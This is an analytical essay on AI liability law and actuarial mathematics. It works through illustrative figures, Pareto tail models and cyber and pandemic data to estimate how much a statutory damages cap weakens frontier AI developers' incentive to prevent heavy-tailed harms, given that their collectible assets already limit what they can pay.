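# How Much Deterrence a Liability Cap Removes When AI Harms Are Heavy-Tailed

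## Why a cap and a firm's assets limit the same payment

Liability for accidents is the legal duty to pay for harm done to other people. Tort law, which lets injured people sue for compensation, already applies to frontier AI developers, the few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, that build the most capable general-purpose AI systems. Damages compensate victims, and the prospect of paying them also gives a company a reason to prevent the injury. This effect is called deterrence.

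A statutory cap limits the damages victims can recover from one company for one event. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, argues that without a cap, insurance premiums for AI catastrophes would be prohibitive. But a cap may weaken deterrence, because a developer that will never pay more than the cap has less reason to prevent a disaster that would cost more. A developer also cannot pay more than it has, so the deterrence a cap removes depends on how much more than the cap the developer could have paid.

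### How liability deters

A company that expects to pay for harm can compare the price of a precaution with the damages it would save. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) describes a developer whose researchers prompt a new model to write a computer worm during testing. The worm escapes the test environment and damages property worldwide, and the developer may be liable for careless containment.

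In an invented example of that case, the worm would do $1 billion of damage, the chance of an escape is 2% a year, and better containment would cut the chance to 1% for $5 million a year. The developer's expected liability is the probability of a harmful event multiplied by the average amount the developer would pay for one. If the developer had to pay for all the damage, containment would cut its expected liability from $20 million a year to $10 million, which is twice what containment costs. If the developer could never pay more than $100 million, the worm would do the same damage, but containment would cut expected liability only from $2 million a year to $1 million. A developer that considers only its own costs would not spend $5 million to save $1 million.

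Whether the developer owes anything depends on the liability rule. Under negligence, it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care, while under strict liability it pays for the harm it causes even if it took all due care. The law professor Gabriel Weil gives blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger as the traditional examples of strict liability in *Your AI Breaks It?*. Strict liability also gives people a reason to take precautions that courts have trouble checking. In an example from Shavell (2018), a driver may text at the wheel under negligence because the texting would be difficult to prove, but under strict liability the driver pays for the crash whether or not it can be proved. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes the choice between the two rules as a core dispute over AI agents. The model bill in the Future of Life Institute's *Holding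 AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm they cause.

Liability can affect both a firm's care, meaning spending or effort that lowers the probability or size of harm, and its activity level, meaning how much of the risky activity it undertakes. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) illustrates the difference with driving, where miles driven are the activity level and caution per mile is care. Negligence cases mostly concern care. In an example from *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026), a truck driver takes a long route to the grocery store because it is prettier. The detour puts more pedestrians at risk, but few judges would let a jury find it negligent. Strict liability would make the driver bear the cost of the extra risk.

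For AI, the line between care and activity is disputed. Weil expects courts to ask whether a developer followed established safety practices, not whether it was reasonable to train and deploy a poorly understood system at all. Ramakrishnan replies that releasing a model despite a substantial remaining risk can itself count as a lack of care, and points out that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug it knows to be too harmful for anyone to use. Their disagreement affects which disasters a developer is liable for, but not the arithmetic that follows, because harm (X) here means the full money value of the damage from one event for which the developer is legally liable. Strict liability makes the developer liable for more events than negligence does.

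### One payment, two ceilings

A firm is judgment-proof when it cannot pay in full the damages it owes. Even a very rich company is judgment-proof if the disaster is large enough. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) describes liability as "effectively capped" at the firm's ability to pay.

What counts is the firm's collectible assets (A), the amount victims could actually obtain from it after the event. That can be far below its stock market value. Baker (2026), in *AI Safety Is Underfunded by Design*, assumes for the sake of example that a company worth $800 billion has only $400 billion to lose in damages, since much of its value is goodwill and a judgment of that size would bankrupt it. Write c for the cap. The developer pays the harm, the cap or its collectible assets, whichever is smallest:

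payment = min(X, c, A)

The smaller of c and A is the payment limit. The larger one has no effect on the payment.

A small lottery makes this concrete. Suppose that an AI accident for which the developer is liable does $1 billion of harm with probability 90%, $50 billion with probability 9%, and $5 trillion with probability 1%. The probabilities are invented. The amounts at least resemble ones that people discuss: California's 2025 AI transparency law singles out incidents that cause more than $1 billion in damage, GovAI's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* considers attacks costing $10 billion and $100 billion, and $5 trillion is a common figure in arguments about insolvency. Average harm per accident is then

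0.90 × $1 billion + 0.09 × $50 billion + 0.01 × $5 trillion = $55.4 billion.

Give the developer $400 billion of collectible assets and try several caps.

| Cap | Payment after $1 billion of harm | Payment after $50 billion | Payment after $5 trillion | Average payment per accident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1 billion | $50 billion | $400 billion | $9.4 billion |
| $1 trillion | $1 billion | $50 billion | $400 billion | $9.4 billion |
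| $100 billion | $1 billion | $50 billion | $100 billion | $6.4 billion |
| $10 billion | $1 billion | $10 billion | $10 billion | $1.9 billion |

The $1 trillion cap doesn't change the payment, because the developer runs out of money first. The $100 billion cap lowers the average payment by $3 billion, all of it from the worst outcome. The $10 billion cap lowers it by $7.5 billion, and nearly half of that ($3.6 billion) comes from the middle outcome, which the developer could have paid for in full. If accidents happen once in a hundred years on average, the developer's expected liability is $94 million a year without a cap and $19 million with a $10 billion cap. The expected harm is $554 million a year.

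The same cap can limit what one firm pays without affecting another. A developer with $20 billion of collectible assets pays $2.9 billion per accident on average, and a $100 billion cap doesn't change that average because the developer's assets already limit any payment to $20 billion.

Once a developer owes the most it can be made to pay, additional harm costs it nothing. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer with assets of less than $1 trillion that can release a model in either of two ways. One carries a 1% risk of $1 trillion in property damage, while the other carries a 1% risk of $5 trillion and earns more profit. Under strict liability, the developer loses everything in either disaster, so liability gives it no reason to prefer the safer release. Under negligence, it has some reason, because a jury may find that it took enough care and owes nothing. A cap below the developer's assets makes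 it indifferent in the same way, but at a lower level of harm. With a $10 billion cap, the developer pays the same damages for a $50 billion accident as for a $5 trillion one.

A cap and insolvency are equivalent only in how they limit damages. A developer that pays a capped judgment may stay in business, but one that exhausts its assets does not, and its managers may fear that for their own reasons. Lawsuits also hurt companies' reputations, and a cap on damages does not directly limit that harm. Ramakrishnan cites empirical work that found reputational harm to be a stronger deterrent than the money companies lose in court.

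### What a heavy tail does to the average

A distribution is heavy-tailed when very large harms are common enough to strongly affect the average. In the lottery, one accident in a hundred accounts for $50 billion of the $55.4 billion average.

One extreme case can change the average disaster loss far more than it can change average human height. If the tallest man on record, at 2.72 metres, replaced one of a hundred people who were each 1.70 metres tall, their average height would rise by about a centimetre. Friedman cites estimates of $125 billion for Hurricane Katrina and $16 trillion for the cost of the coronavirus pandemic to the United States. If a loss the size of the pandemic's replaced one of a hundred disasters of Katrina's size, the average loss would rise from $125 billion to $284 billion. An estimate based only on the other ninety-nine would be less than half the true average.

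### The argument that a cap costs little, and the reply

If AI harms are heavy-tailed in this way, most of the expected harm may lie beyond what any developer could pay. In the lottery, $46 billion of the $55.4 billion average is harm in excess of $400 billion. The developer would not pay for that part even without a cap, so a cap cannot weaken its reason to prevent it. One could infer that a cap removes little deterrence.

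Trout (2024) comes closest to making this argument. He concedes that a cap might seem to invite carelessness, but answers that insolvency typically limits liability anyway. His claim is narrower than the general one because he proposes a cap "well above the expected solvency of liable parties" together with compulsory insurance. This corresponds to the $1 trillion row of the table with an insurer added. He also doubts that higher stakes would do much to increase safety spending on heavy-tailed risks. He thinks a cap far above roughly $200 billion would reduce AI activity without making developers more careful. These arguments don't justify a $10 billion cap for a company that could pay $400 billion.

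Other writers argue that liability gives companies too little incentive to prevent harms larger than they can pay for, but they don't draw the conclusion about caps. Van der Merwe and colleagues hold that tort law cannot give a company a financial incentive to take proper care against harms larger than its capitalization. The AI policy writer Dean Ball, in a passage that Baker quotes, imagines a cyberattack that uses an Anthropic model and does $5 trillion of damage. He values Anthropic at $800 billion and concludes that companies have "little incentive" to avoid such catastrophes if doing so costs them money now. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, add that insurers' reluctance to write large policies may lead some companies to discount catastrophic risks entirely. A cap would not reduce deterrence for a company that already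 ignores those risks.

Opponents of a cap reply that developers already have too little incentive to prevent harm, and that a cap would reduce it further. Friedman argues that frontier firms underinvest in safety, partly because they are judgment-proof and partly because they are racing one another. Weil opposes a cap modeled on American nuclear law. He thinks such a cap makes sense only if a legislature wants liability to compensate victims rather than prevent catastrophes. Regulators know how to make a nuclear plant safe, he says, but no comparable set of rules exists for frontier AI, so safety depends more on liability. Baker, answering Ball, argues that the prospect of losing the whole company is a large incentive, though smaller than society needs. A cap could therefore still reduce that incentive.

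Part of the disagreement comes from dividing by different totals. The $10 billion cap in the lottery reduces the average payment by $7.5 billion. That is 14% of total expected harm (the share of harm removed) and 80% of what the developer would have paid without a cap (the share of liability removed). The share of liability removed measures how much the cap weakens the incentive the developer actually had, and the share of harm removed is useful for comparing that loss with the whole problem.

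A heavier tail does not automatically favour the cap either. Suppose the probability of the $5 trillion accident rises from 1% to 2% and that of the $1 billion accident falls to 89%. The share of expected liability that a $100 billion cap removes then rises from 32% to 45%, because the developer more often faces a judgment that would exhaust its assets. As a share of expected harm, the liability removed barely changes, from 5.4% to 5.7%. So even if most harm exceeds what the developer could pay, a cap below its assets can still weaken deterrence considerably.

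Estimating how much deterrence a cap removes for real developers requires four inputs. The first is a harm distribution that covers both the severity of the worst accidents and the probability of accidents that cost more than the cap, including those the developer could still pay for. The second is the amount victims could collect after a disaster, which is half the company's market value in Baker's example. The third is a cap of a specific amount for a specific kind of event. The fourth is how precautions reduce harm, because a precaution that halves the chance of every accident halves expected liability at any payment limit, while one that shrinks a $5 trillion disaster to $1 trillion doesn't reduce what a $400 billion developer would pay.

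## Calculating expected liability under a cap and limited assets

The lottery had only three outcomes, but a real accident can do any amount of harm, so the developer's average payment comes from an exceedance curve. For every amount x, the curve gives the probability that an accident does more than x of harm, written P(X > x). Insurers already use such curves. *The Role of Insurance in Power-System Risk Management* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a review of insurance for electricity grids, distinguishes curves for single events from curves for all the losses in a period. A cap on damages applies to one event, so the calculation here uses the curve for a single event, given that it has happened.

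### The area under the curve

The formula for the average payment is easiest to see in a kind of drawing that Philbrick used for insurance claims in *A Practical Guide to the Single Parameter Pareto Distribution* (1985). Here, each of a hundred accidents is a column one unit wide and as tall as the harm it did. The columns stand in order from shortest to tallest, with a horizontal line drawn at height d. The column area below the line is the total harm when every accident worse than d counts as exactly d.

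Now measure that area in thin horizontal strips. The strip at height x crosses every column taller than x, so its width is the number of accidents that did more than x of harm. Dividing by a hundred turns the width into a proportion, which is the exceedance probability at x. Adding up the strips from 0 to d gives the limited expected value, the average harm per event when all harm above d counts as d:

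L(d) = ∫₀ᵈ P(X > x) dx

Calculus gives the same result. If harm has density f, the average of the limited harm is ∫₀ᵈ x f(x) dx + d × P(X > d). Integrating the first term by parts turns it into −d × P(X > d) + ∫₀ᵈ P(X > x) dx. The two terms in d × P(X > d) cancel, which leaves the area, ∫₀ᵈ P(X > x) dx.

The lottery is a quick check. Its exceedance probability is 100% up to $1 billion of harm, 10% from there to $50 billion, and 1% from there to $5 trillion. For a developer with $400 billion of collectible assets and no cap, the area is

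L($400 billion) = 1.00 × $1 billion + 0.10 × $49 billion + 0.01 × $350 billion = $9.4 billion,

the same average payment as before.

It makes no difference to this formula whether d is a cap or the developer's assets. The economists Dari Mattiacci and de Geest (2003), in *Judgment Proofness Under Four Different Precaution Technologies*, treat limited assets and legal caps as one threshold, t, and the amount their injurer expects to pay per accident is L(t) under another name. A developer's expected liability is therefore

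probability of an event × L(payment limit).

The height of the curve also shows how much a slightly higher cap adds to the average payment. If the cap rises by a dollar, the developer pays a dollar more in accidents that do more harm than the cap, and nothing more in the others. In the lottery, raising the cap from $10 billion to $11 billion adds $100 million to the average payment, because one accident in ten does more than $11 billion of harm. Raising it from $100 billion to $101 billion adds only $10 million.

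### Layers of cover

Actuaries calculate L(d) routinely, because most insurance policies have a limit. *Modeling Claim Severity*, a chapter of an online actuarial textbook, derives the same integral for a policy under which the insurer pays losses up to a fixed limit and the policyholder bears the rest. Similarly, when an AI developer's payment has a limit, the victims bear any loss above it unless somebody else compensates them.

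Reinsurers, which insure insurance companies, often cover only the part of a loss between two amounts, called a layer. The layer's average cost per event is the limited expected value at the top minus the limited expected value at the bottom. In an example of Philbrick's, every claim is at least $25,000 and the tail index is 1.5. An insurer that pays at most $500,000 per claim would pay $63,820 on average. A reinsurer that covers the layer from $25,000 to $500,000 would pay $25,000 less, or $38,820 per claim on average, and about $272,000 in total if it expects seven claims.

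A cap below a developer's assets shifts a layer of this kind from the developer to the victims. The layer runs from the cap, c, to the developer's assets, A, so the cap reduces the developer's liability by an average of L(A) − L(c) per event. In the lottery, the $10 billion cap removed the layer from $10 billion to $400 billion, which reduced liability by an average of $7.5 billion per accident.

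Past losses alone are a poor guide to what a high layer is worth. In *Basics of Reinsurance Pricing*, Clark (1996) describes a problem that actuaries call free cover. If an insurer's largest past loss is $500,000 and a reinsurer prices cover by averaging past losses, the reinsurer will charge the same for a layer that ends at $1 million as for one that ends at $500,000, so the cover between those amounts is free. Similarly, if no AI accident has yet done more harm than a proposed cap, an average of past accidents would imply that the cap removes no liability. Fitting a curve to the losses avoids this problem, but the result depends on the curve's shape. Clark warns that prices for high layers become very sensitive to the parameter that sets the thickness of the tail.

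### The Pareto formula

The Pareto distribution is the simplest heavy-tailed curve and a common choice for large insurance losses. Every event does at least some minimum harm, m, and above the minimum the exceedance probability falls as a power of the harm:

P(X > x) = (m/x)^α for x ≥ m.

The power α is the tail index. If α is 2, a tenfold increase in harm divides the probability by 100. If α is 1, it divides the probability by 10, and if α is 0.5, by about 3.

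The area under this curve has two parts. From 0 to m the probability is 100%, which contributes m. From m to d the contribution is the integral of (m/x)^α, or m^α × [d^(1−α) − m^(1−α)]/(1−α). Taking m outside the brackets gives, for any d of at least m,

L(d) = m[1 + ((d/m)^(1−α) − 1)/(1−α)].

When α is exactly 1 this expression divides by zero, but the curve is then m/x, whose integral is a logarithm:

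L(d) = m[1 + ln(d/m)].

Sahasrabuddhe (2021), in *The Single Parameter Pareto Revisited*, derives the same formula with every loss divided by the minimum. This version makes it clear that, apart from the scale, only the ratio of d to m matters. Doubling every amount doubles the averages and leaves the percentages unchanged.

Without a limit, the average harm is mα/(α − 1) when α is above 1, or 2m when α is 2 and 3m when α is 1.5. When α is 1 or less, the average is infinite because the area keeps growing without bound as d increases. A developer's expected payment can still be calculated, because its payment always has a limit. Sahasrabuddhe makes the same point about insurance, telling actuaries that they need not "fear" an α below 1 in most of their work.

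The calculation needs a finite figure for total expected harm, so it sets a maximum harm, M, and counts any harm above M as M. Total expected harm per event is then L(M). Philbrick also recommends an upper bound for insurance losses. A fire cannot destroy more than a building's full value. Liability claims have no such natural bound, but he still thought the Pareto distribution's tail was too thick at extremely high amounts to match the data.

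He also distinguishes counting losses above the maximum as equal to it from discarding them, a choice that can greatly change average harm. With an index of 0.5, a minimum of $100 million and a maximum of $100 trillion, one event in a thousand reaches the maximum. If those events count as $100 trillion each, average harm is $200 billion, and they make up half of it. If they are discarded, the average drops to $100 billion. Counting them at the maximum also has the advantage of leaving the curve below M unchanged, so L(c) and L(A) don't depend on M. Discarding them would make every smaller loss slightly more probable.

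### Three measures

L(d) gives general formulas for the two shares from the lottery, and for a third percentage.

- Harm beyond assets = 1 − L(A)/L(M). This is the part of total expected harm that the developer could not pay for even if the law set no cap.
- Share of liability removed = 1 − L(payment limit)/L(A).
- Share of harm removed = [L(A) − L(payment limit)]/L(M).

The probability of an event appears in the top and bottom of each fraction, so it cancels. Someone who expects a disaster once in ten years and someone who expects one once in ten thousand years can agree on all three percentages, provided they agree on how harm is distributed when a disaster happens. They will still disagree about expected liability in dollars, which matters because halving it affects a company that expects to pay $1 million a year much less than one that expects to pay $1 billion.

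The measures fit together in one equation:

share of harm removed = share of liability removed × (1 − harm beyond assets).

If 90% of expected harm lies beyond the developer's assets, the developer could pay for at most 10% of expected harm even without a cap. A cap of zero would remove all of the developer's liability, but that liability would cover at most 10% of expected harm.

Any cap at or above the developer's assets removes no expected liability, like the $1 trillion cap in the lottery. L(payment limit) then equals L(A), and both shares are zero whatever the tail index. This holds only if nobody else pays on the developer's behalf. An insurer could pay victims more than the developer owns, and a cap above A might then limit the insurer's payment.

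### A worked case

Suppose a harmful event does at least $100 million of damage. The liability cap is $10 billion, the developer has $100 billion of collectible assets, and the calculation ignores damage above $100 trillion. These round numbers keep the arithmetic simple. They and the results below are illustrations, not estimates of AI risk, and don't describe any actual developer.

Start with a tail index of 1. The cap is 100 times the minimum harm, the assets are 1,000 times the minimum, and the maximum is a million times the minimum. The logarithmic formula gives

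L(c) = $100 million × (1 + ln 100) = $561 million

L(A) = $100 million × (1 + ln 1,000) = $791 million

L(M) = $100 million × (1 + ln 1,000,000) = $1,482 million.

Without a cap, the developer would pay an average of $791 million per event out of $1,482 million of expected harm, because its assets could not cover the other 47%. The cap lowers the average payment by $230 million, which is 29% of what the developer would have paid and 16% of all expected harm. If such events happen once in a hundred years, the cap lowers the developer's expected liability from $7.9 million a year to $5.6 million.

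The other rows of the table repeat the calculation with different tail indices. Philbrick gives 0.7 to 2.0 as the typical range for insurance claims. Choosing an index for AI harms requires evidence that the formula doesn't provide.

| Tail index (α) | L(c), average payment with the cap | L(A), average payment without it | L(M), average harm | Harm beyond assets | Share of liability removed | Share of harm removed |
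|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $199 million | $199.9 million | $200 million | 0.05% | 0.45% | 0.45% |
| 1.5 | $280 million | $294 million | $300 million | 2% | 4.7% | 4.6% |
| 1 | $561 million | $791 million | $1.48 billion | 47% | 29% | 16% |
| 0.74 | $989 million | $2.03 billion | $13.7 billion | 85% | 51% | 7.6% |
| 0.5 | $1.9 billion | $6.22 billion | $199.9 billion | 97% | 69% | 2.2% |

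The last row can easily be checked by hand. With an index of 0.5, the formula reduces to L(d) = m[2√(d/m) − 1]. Since c/m is 100, and its square root is 10, L(c) is 19 times the minimum harm, or $1.9 billion.

At an index of 2, the cap hardly matters by any measure. Only one event in 10,000 does more than $10 billion of harm, and almost all expected harm comes from events that the developer would pay for in full with or without the cap. At 1.5, the cap still removes less than 5% of liability. As the tail gets heavier still, the share of liability removed keeps rising, but the share of harm removed peaks at just under 16%, at an index of about 1.04, and then falls almost to nothing.

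### Why the two shares part

Splitting expected harm into tenfold layers explains the pattern. The next table shows the average harm per event within each layer for three of the indices.

| Layer of harm | α = 1.5 | α = 1 | α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First $100 million | $100 million | $100 million | $100 million |
| $100 million to $1 billion | $137 million | $230 million | $432 million |
| $1 billion to $10 billion | $43 million | $230 million | $1.37 billion |
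| $10 billion to $100 billion (removed by the cap) | $14 million | $230 million | $4.32 billion |
| $100 billion to $1 trillion | $4 million | $230 million | $13.7 billion |
| $1 trillion to $10 trillion | $1 million | $230 million | $43.2 billion |
| $10 trillion to $100 trillion | $0.4 million | $230 million | $137 billion |

When the index α is 1, every tenfold layer above the minimum has the same expected loss. Clark notes, as a curiosity of one of the curves reinsurers use, that layers with the same ratio of top to bottom have equal expected losses. For any other index, each tenfold layer's expected loss is 10^(1−α) times that of the layer below it. It falls to about a third at each step when α is 1.5 and roughly triples when α is 0.5.

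The cap always removes the layer from $10 billion to $100 billion. The share of liability removed is that layer divided by everything the developer would pay without a cap, which is the layer plus the three rows above it in the table. The share of harm removed is the layer divided by the whole column. A heavier tail raises the share of liability removed because the layer grows relative to smaller losses, but it eventually lowers the share of harm removed because the layer shrinks relative to losses beyond $100 billion. When α is 0.5, the layer is more than twice as large as all the smaller losses combined, but the next larger layer is three times its size.

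The same cap can therefore look trivial or severe, depending on the measure. At an index of 0.5, it removes an amount of liability equal to 2.2% of expected harm and 69% of the developer's expected liability. Moving from an index of 1 to 0.5 lowers the first share and sharply raises the second. The amount removed per event rises nearly nineteenfold, from $230 million to $4.3 billion, but the share of harm falls because total harm grows even faster. Which share is the better guide to a developer's behaviour depends on the precautions it can take.

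Those percentages are averages, but the cap affects only the largest harms. With an index of 0.74, it removes 51% of expected liability but changes the payment only in the 3.3% of events that do more than $10 billion of harm. A developer that escaped half of all lawsuits would save nearly the same amount on average, but on small accidents as well as large ones. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan show in *Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers* that the two kinds of reduction have the same effect on care only in special circumstances, so a cap that removes half of expected liability generally won't affect care the way a 50% discount on all damages would.

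### The ceiling on the share of liability removed

However heavy the tail, the share of liability removed cannot exceed 1 − c/A. In the worked case the ceiling is 90%, because the cap is a tenth of the developer's assets. It follows from the shape of the exceedance curve, which never rises: an accident cannot be more likely to do over $50 billion of harm than over $10 billion. The average height of the curve between 0 and c is therefore at least as great as its average height between 0 and A. In symbols, L(c)/c ≥ L(A)/A, and rearranging gives

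1 − L(c)/L(A) ≤ 1 − c/A.

Insurers know the same fact as a property of exposure curves, which show how much of the expected loss falls below each fraction of the maximum loss. Such a curve starts at 0, ends at 1, never decreases and is concave, or bends downwards (Gatti, 2024, *Modeling lower-truncated and right-censored insurance claims with an extension of the MBBEFD*). It therefore cannot fall below the straight line joining its endpoints. If A is the maximum loss, the line's height at c is c/A.

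The share reaches the ceiling only if every accident does at least A of harm. Each accident would then cost the developer all its assets without a cap and c with one. A Pareto distribution approaches this case as its index falls towards zero. In the worked case, an index of 0.1 gives a share of 87%, compared with the ceiling of 90%.

The argument does not require a Pareto distribution. In the lottery, with $400 billion of assets, the ceiling for a $10 billion cap is 97.5%, and the cap actually removed 80% of expected liability. For a $100 billion cap, the ceiling is 75%, and the cap removed 32%. The ceiling is most useful when the cap is close to the developer's assets. A cap set at nine-tenths of A removes at most a tenth of expected liability, whatever the distribution of harms. A cap set at a hundredth of A could remove anything from almost nothing to 99%, depending on the distribution.

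For the same reason, the same cap removes a larger share of expected liability for developers with more assets. With a tail index of 1, the $10 billion cap removes 11% of expected liability for a developer with $20 billion of assets and 45% for one with $1 trillion.

### When the tail index is uncertain

Someone who is unsure of the index should average the dollar amounts, not the percentages. Suppose the index is equally likely to be 1.5 or 0.5, and the probability of an event is the same in both cases. The expected payment per event is $3.26 billion without the cap (halfway between $294 million and $6.22 billion) and $1.09 billion with it, so the cap removes 67% of expected liability. Averaging the percentages removed in the two cases would give only 37%.

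The result is close to the 69% for the heavier tail alone, because the heavier tail accounts for nearly all of the dollars. For the same reason, the share of harm removed is 2.2%, the same as if the index were certainly 0.5. A modest probability of a very heavy tail can largely determine both results, and using a single "best guess" index would hide this.

### Changing the minimum and the maximum

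The minimum and maximum harm are modelling choices. The table shows which results depend on them by varying one at a time, with the tail index held at 1.

| | Harm beyond assets | Share of liability removed | Share of harm removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original case | 47% | 29% | 16% |
| Minimum harm of $10 million | 40% | 23% | 13% |
| Minimum harm of $1 billion | 55% | 41% | 18% |
| Maximum harm of $10 trillion | 37% | 29% | 18% |
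| Maximum harm of $1,000 trillion | 54% | 29% | 13% |

A higher minimum raises all three results. Philbrick points out that when losses follow a Pareto distribution, those above any higher threshold do too, with the same index. Raising the minimum from $100 million to $1 billion is therefore the same as ignoring every event that does less than $1 billion of harm. The developer pays for those events in full with or without a cap, so leaving them out reduces the total but not the amount the cap removes, which becomes a larger share of the total.

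Two analysts could report different shares of expected liability removed by the same cap, for the same risk, if they disagree about which accidents are big enough to include. With an index of 1, if events of at least $100 million happen once in a hundred years, events of at least $1 billion happen once in a thousand. The cap removes $2.3 million a year of expected liability whichever threshold is used. That is 29% of the $7.9 million expected from all events of at least $100 million, but 41% of the $5.6 million expected from those of at least $1 billion.

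When the tail is very heavy, a rough estimate of the minimum is enough. With an index of 1.5, raising the minimum from $10 million to $1 billion increases the share of liability removed from 1.5% to 15%. With an index of 0.5, the share rises only from 69% to 72%, because small events contribute so little to the total. As the minimum approaches zero, the share also approaches zero for any index of 1 or more. For an index below 1, it approaches 1 − (c/A)^(1−α), which is 68% for an index of 0.5 and 45% for an index of 0.74.

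The maximum, by contrast, doesn't affect the share of liability removed as long as it is at least as large as the developer's assets, because payments don't depend on how far harm exceeds those assets. It affects the other two results more as the tail gets heavier. With an index of 1.5, the share of harm removed is 4.6% whether the maximum is $10 trillion or $1,000 trillion. With an index of 0.5, it is 6.8% with a maximum of $10 trillion, 2.2% with $100 trillion and 0.7% with $1,000 trillion.

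If the tail index is 1 or less, a large enough maximum possible harm makes the share of expected harm that the cap removes arbitrarily small. Anyone who defends a cap because it removes only a small share of expected harm therefore also has to defend a figure for the worst possible disaster.

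## Choosing a harm distribution for AI

The calculation needs an exceedance curve, but AI accidents have produced too few large losses to estimate one. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) points out that no histories of closed insurance claims exist yet for AI agents, and tests its pricing method on simulated customers and recorded agent runs instead. To estimate the tail of the curve, an analyst can use the tail index of a hazard with a longer record, or write scenarios and ask experts how likely and how costly each one is.

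### AI losses so far

Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, compiled one index of incidents involving frontier AI and another of its usage. Each year from 2023 to 2025, incidents roughly doubled and usage grew about 4.5-fold, so incidents per unit of usage fell by about 80% over the period. They warn that the data are noisy and cover a short period. Over roughly the same years, the worst losses grew. In 2022, Air Canada's chatbot described a refund policy that didn't exist. By 2025, Google faced a suit over false statements in its AI search results that cost a Minnesota solar company tens of millions of dollars in contracts. Plaintiffs were also bringing wrongful-death cases that could each settle for millions.

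The growth in the worst losses matters more for a cap than the incident rate does. A lower incident rate means a developer pays less often, but it doesn't change the share of liability that the cap removes. However, except for copyright cases over training data, all of these losses are below the $100 million minimum in the illustrative case. They give almost no information about accidents that would cost more than a $10 billion cap.

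Trout and colleagues write that losses "could become heavy-tailed" if companies make little effort to control the worst risks. This is partly because three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments, so one defect could harm thousands of customers at once. They also doubt that past losses will predict future ones, because the length of tasks agents can finish alone doubles about every four months.

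### A tail index from cyber insurance

Cyber incidents are probably the closest substitute, since they also spread through software that many organizations share. In *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026) looked for a tail in insurance claims from 2020 to 2024. They started from a catalogue of major cyber events, which lists only 24 in 30 years that cost at least $800 million, six of them in the last decade. That is too few to fit a curve, so they added smaller events that hit several organizations at once, which they call kittens.

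They used Google's Gemini model to separate isolated claims from claims that shared a cause, and kept events with at least two victims. This gave them more than 150 events, linked to over 5,000 claims. They checked 300 of the linked claims by hand and found four errors.

The claims did not show what each event had cost, because an insurer pays nothing below the deductible or above the policy limit. So Henderson and colleagues measured each event's size by the number of organizations that filed claims for it, giving each claim more weight in years with fewer claims. Four events in the period were known to have cost about $1 billion or more: the MOVEit file-transfer breach, the attacks on Change Healthcare and CDK Global, and the faulty CrowdStrike update. All four ranked among the ten largest by weighted number of victims, and three of them were the top three.

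The best-fitting power law had a density exponent of 1.74, which means a tail index of 0.74. Events above a given size are therefore about 5.5 times as likely as events above ten times that size. The fit was tested by generating artificial datasets from this power law and fitting a new power law to each one. The fit was worse than for the real data in a proportion of 0.524 of the artificial datasets, far above the 0.1 threshold for rejecting a power law.

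The two exponents are easy to confuse. The density describes how common events of about a given size are, while the tail index describes how common events above that size are. Integrating a density proportional to x^(−1.74) from x upwards gives something proportional to x^(−0.74), so the density exponent is always one more than the tail index. One equation in the paper prints 10^(−1.74) where the result, 0.183, corresponds to 10^(−0.74). In the illustrative case, with a $10 billion cap and $100 billion of assets, using 1.74 as the tail index would put the expected liability removed by the cap at 1.6% instead of 51%, and harm beyond assets at 0.3% instead of 85%.

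To estimate how often large events occur, Henderson and colleagues resampled their data 10,000 times and refitted the curve each time.

| Size of event | Average return period | Standard deviation across fits |
|---|---|---|
| As large as MOVEit | 4.2 years | 2.9 years |
| 10 times as large | 27.8 years | 40.2 years |
| 100 times as large | 205.9 years | 621.0 years |

With MOVEit valued at $2 billion, a $200 billion loss is estimated to occur about once in 206 years. The standard deviation is three times as large. Averaging return periods also makes such losses look rarer than averaging their probabilities would. If two equally likely fits gave return periods of 50 and 350 years, the average return period would be 200 years, but the average annual probability would be 1.14%, or once in 88 years.

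The older record is another reason to be cautious about frequency. If MOVEit cost $1 billion, nine events between 1998 and 2026 were at least ten times as large, but the fit predicts only one. Henderson and colleagues reply that most of these came before 2005, and that only one event since then was ten times as large as the $1.7 billion CrowdStrike loss.

The index also depends on using the number of victims as a proxy for money. If an event's cost rises in proportion to the number of victims, the index stays at 0.74. If each extra victim loses less, so that cost rises as the number of victims to the power 0.8, the index for money is 0.74/0.8, or about 0.93. If widespread failures also disrupt organizations that were not hit directly, so that the power is 1.2, the index is about 0.62.

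### Pandemics and other hazards

Pandemics resemble some of the worst AI scenarios more closely than cyber incidents do, and the record of pandemics is much longer. Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, studied 72 epidemics since 429 BC that each killed more than 1,000 people. They fitted a power-law tail to the roughly one-third that each killed more than 200,000. They estimated ξ, the reciprocal of the tail index, at 1.62, which gives an index of about 0.62.

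The result hardly changed when every death toll was altered at random by up to 20%, or when up to seven epidemics were dropped. But the tail estimate is based on about 25 events, and the standard error of ξ is 0.52. Moving ξ two standard errors either way gives tail indices from 0.38 to 1.72. In the illustrative case, the cap would remove 76% of expected liability at an index of 0.38 and 2% at 1.72.

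Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021), in *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, used 395 epidemics from 1600 to 1945, though they had death tolls and durations for only 182. They measured intensity as deaths per year divided by the world's population, and found an index of 0.71. One curve fitted intensities across the whole period, but the number of epidemics per year varied ninefold. The return period of an epidemic as intense as the 1918 influenza was 91 years at that time and is about 400 years today. If AI accidents behaved similarly, their frequency could change a great deal without changing the share of liability that a cap removes.

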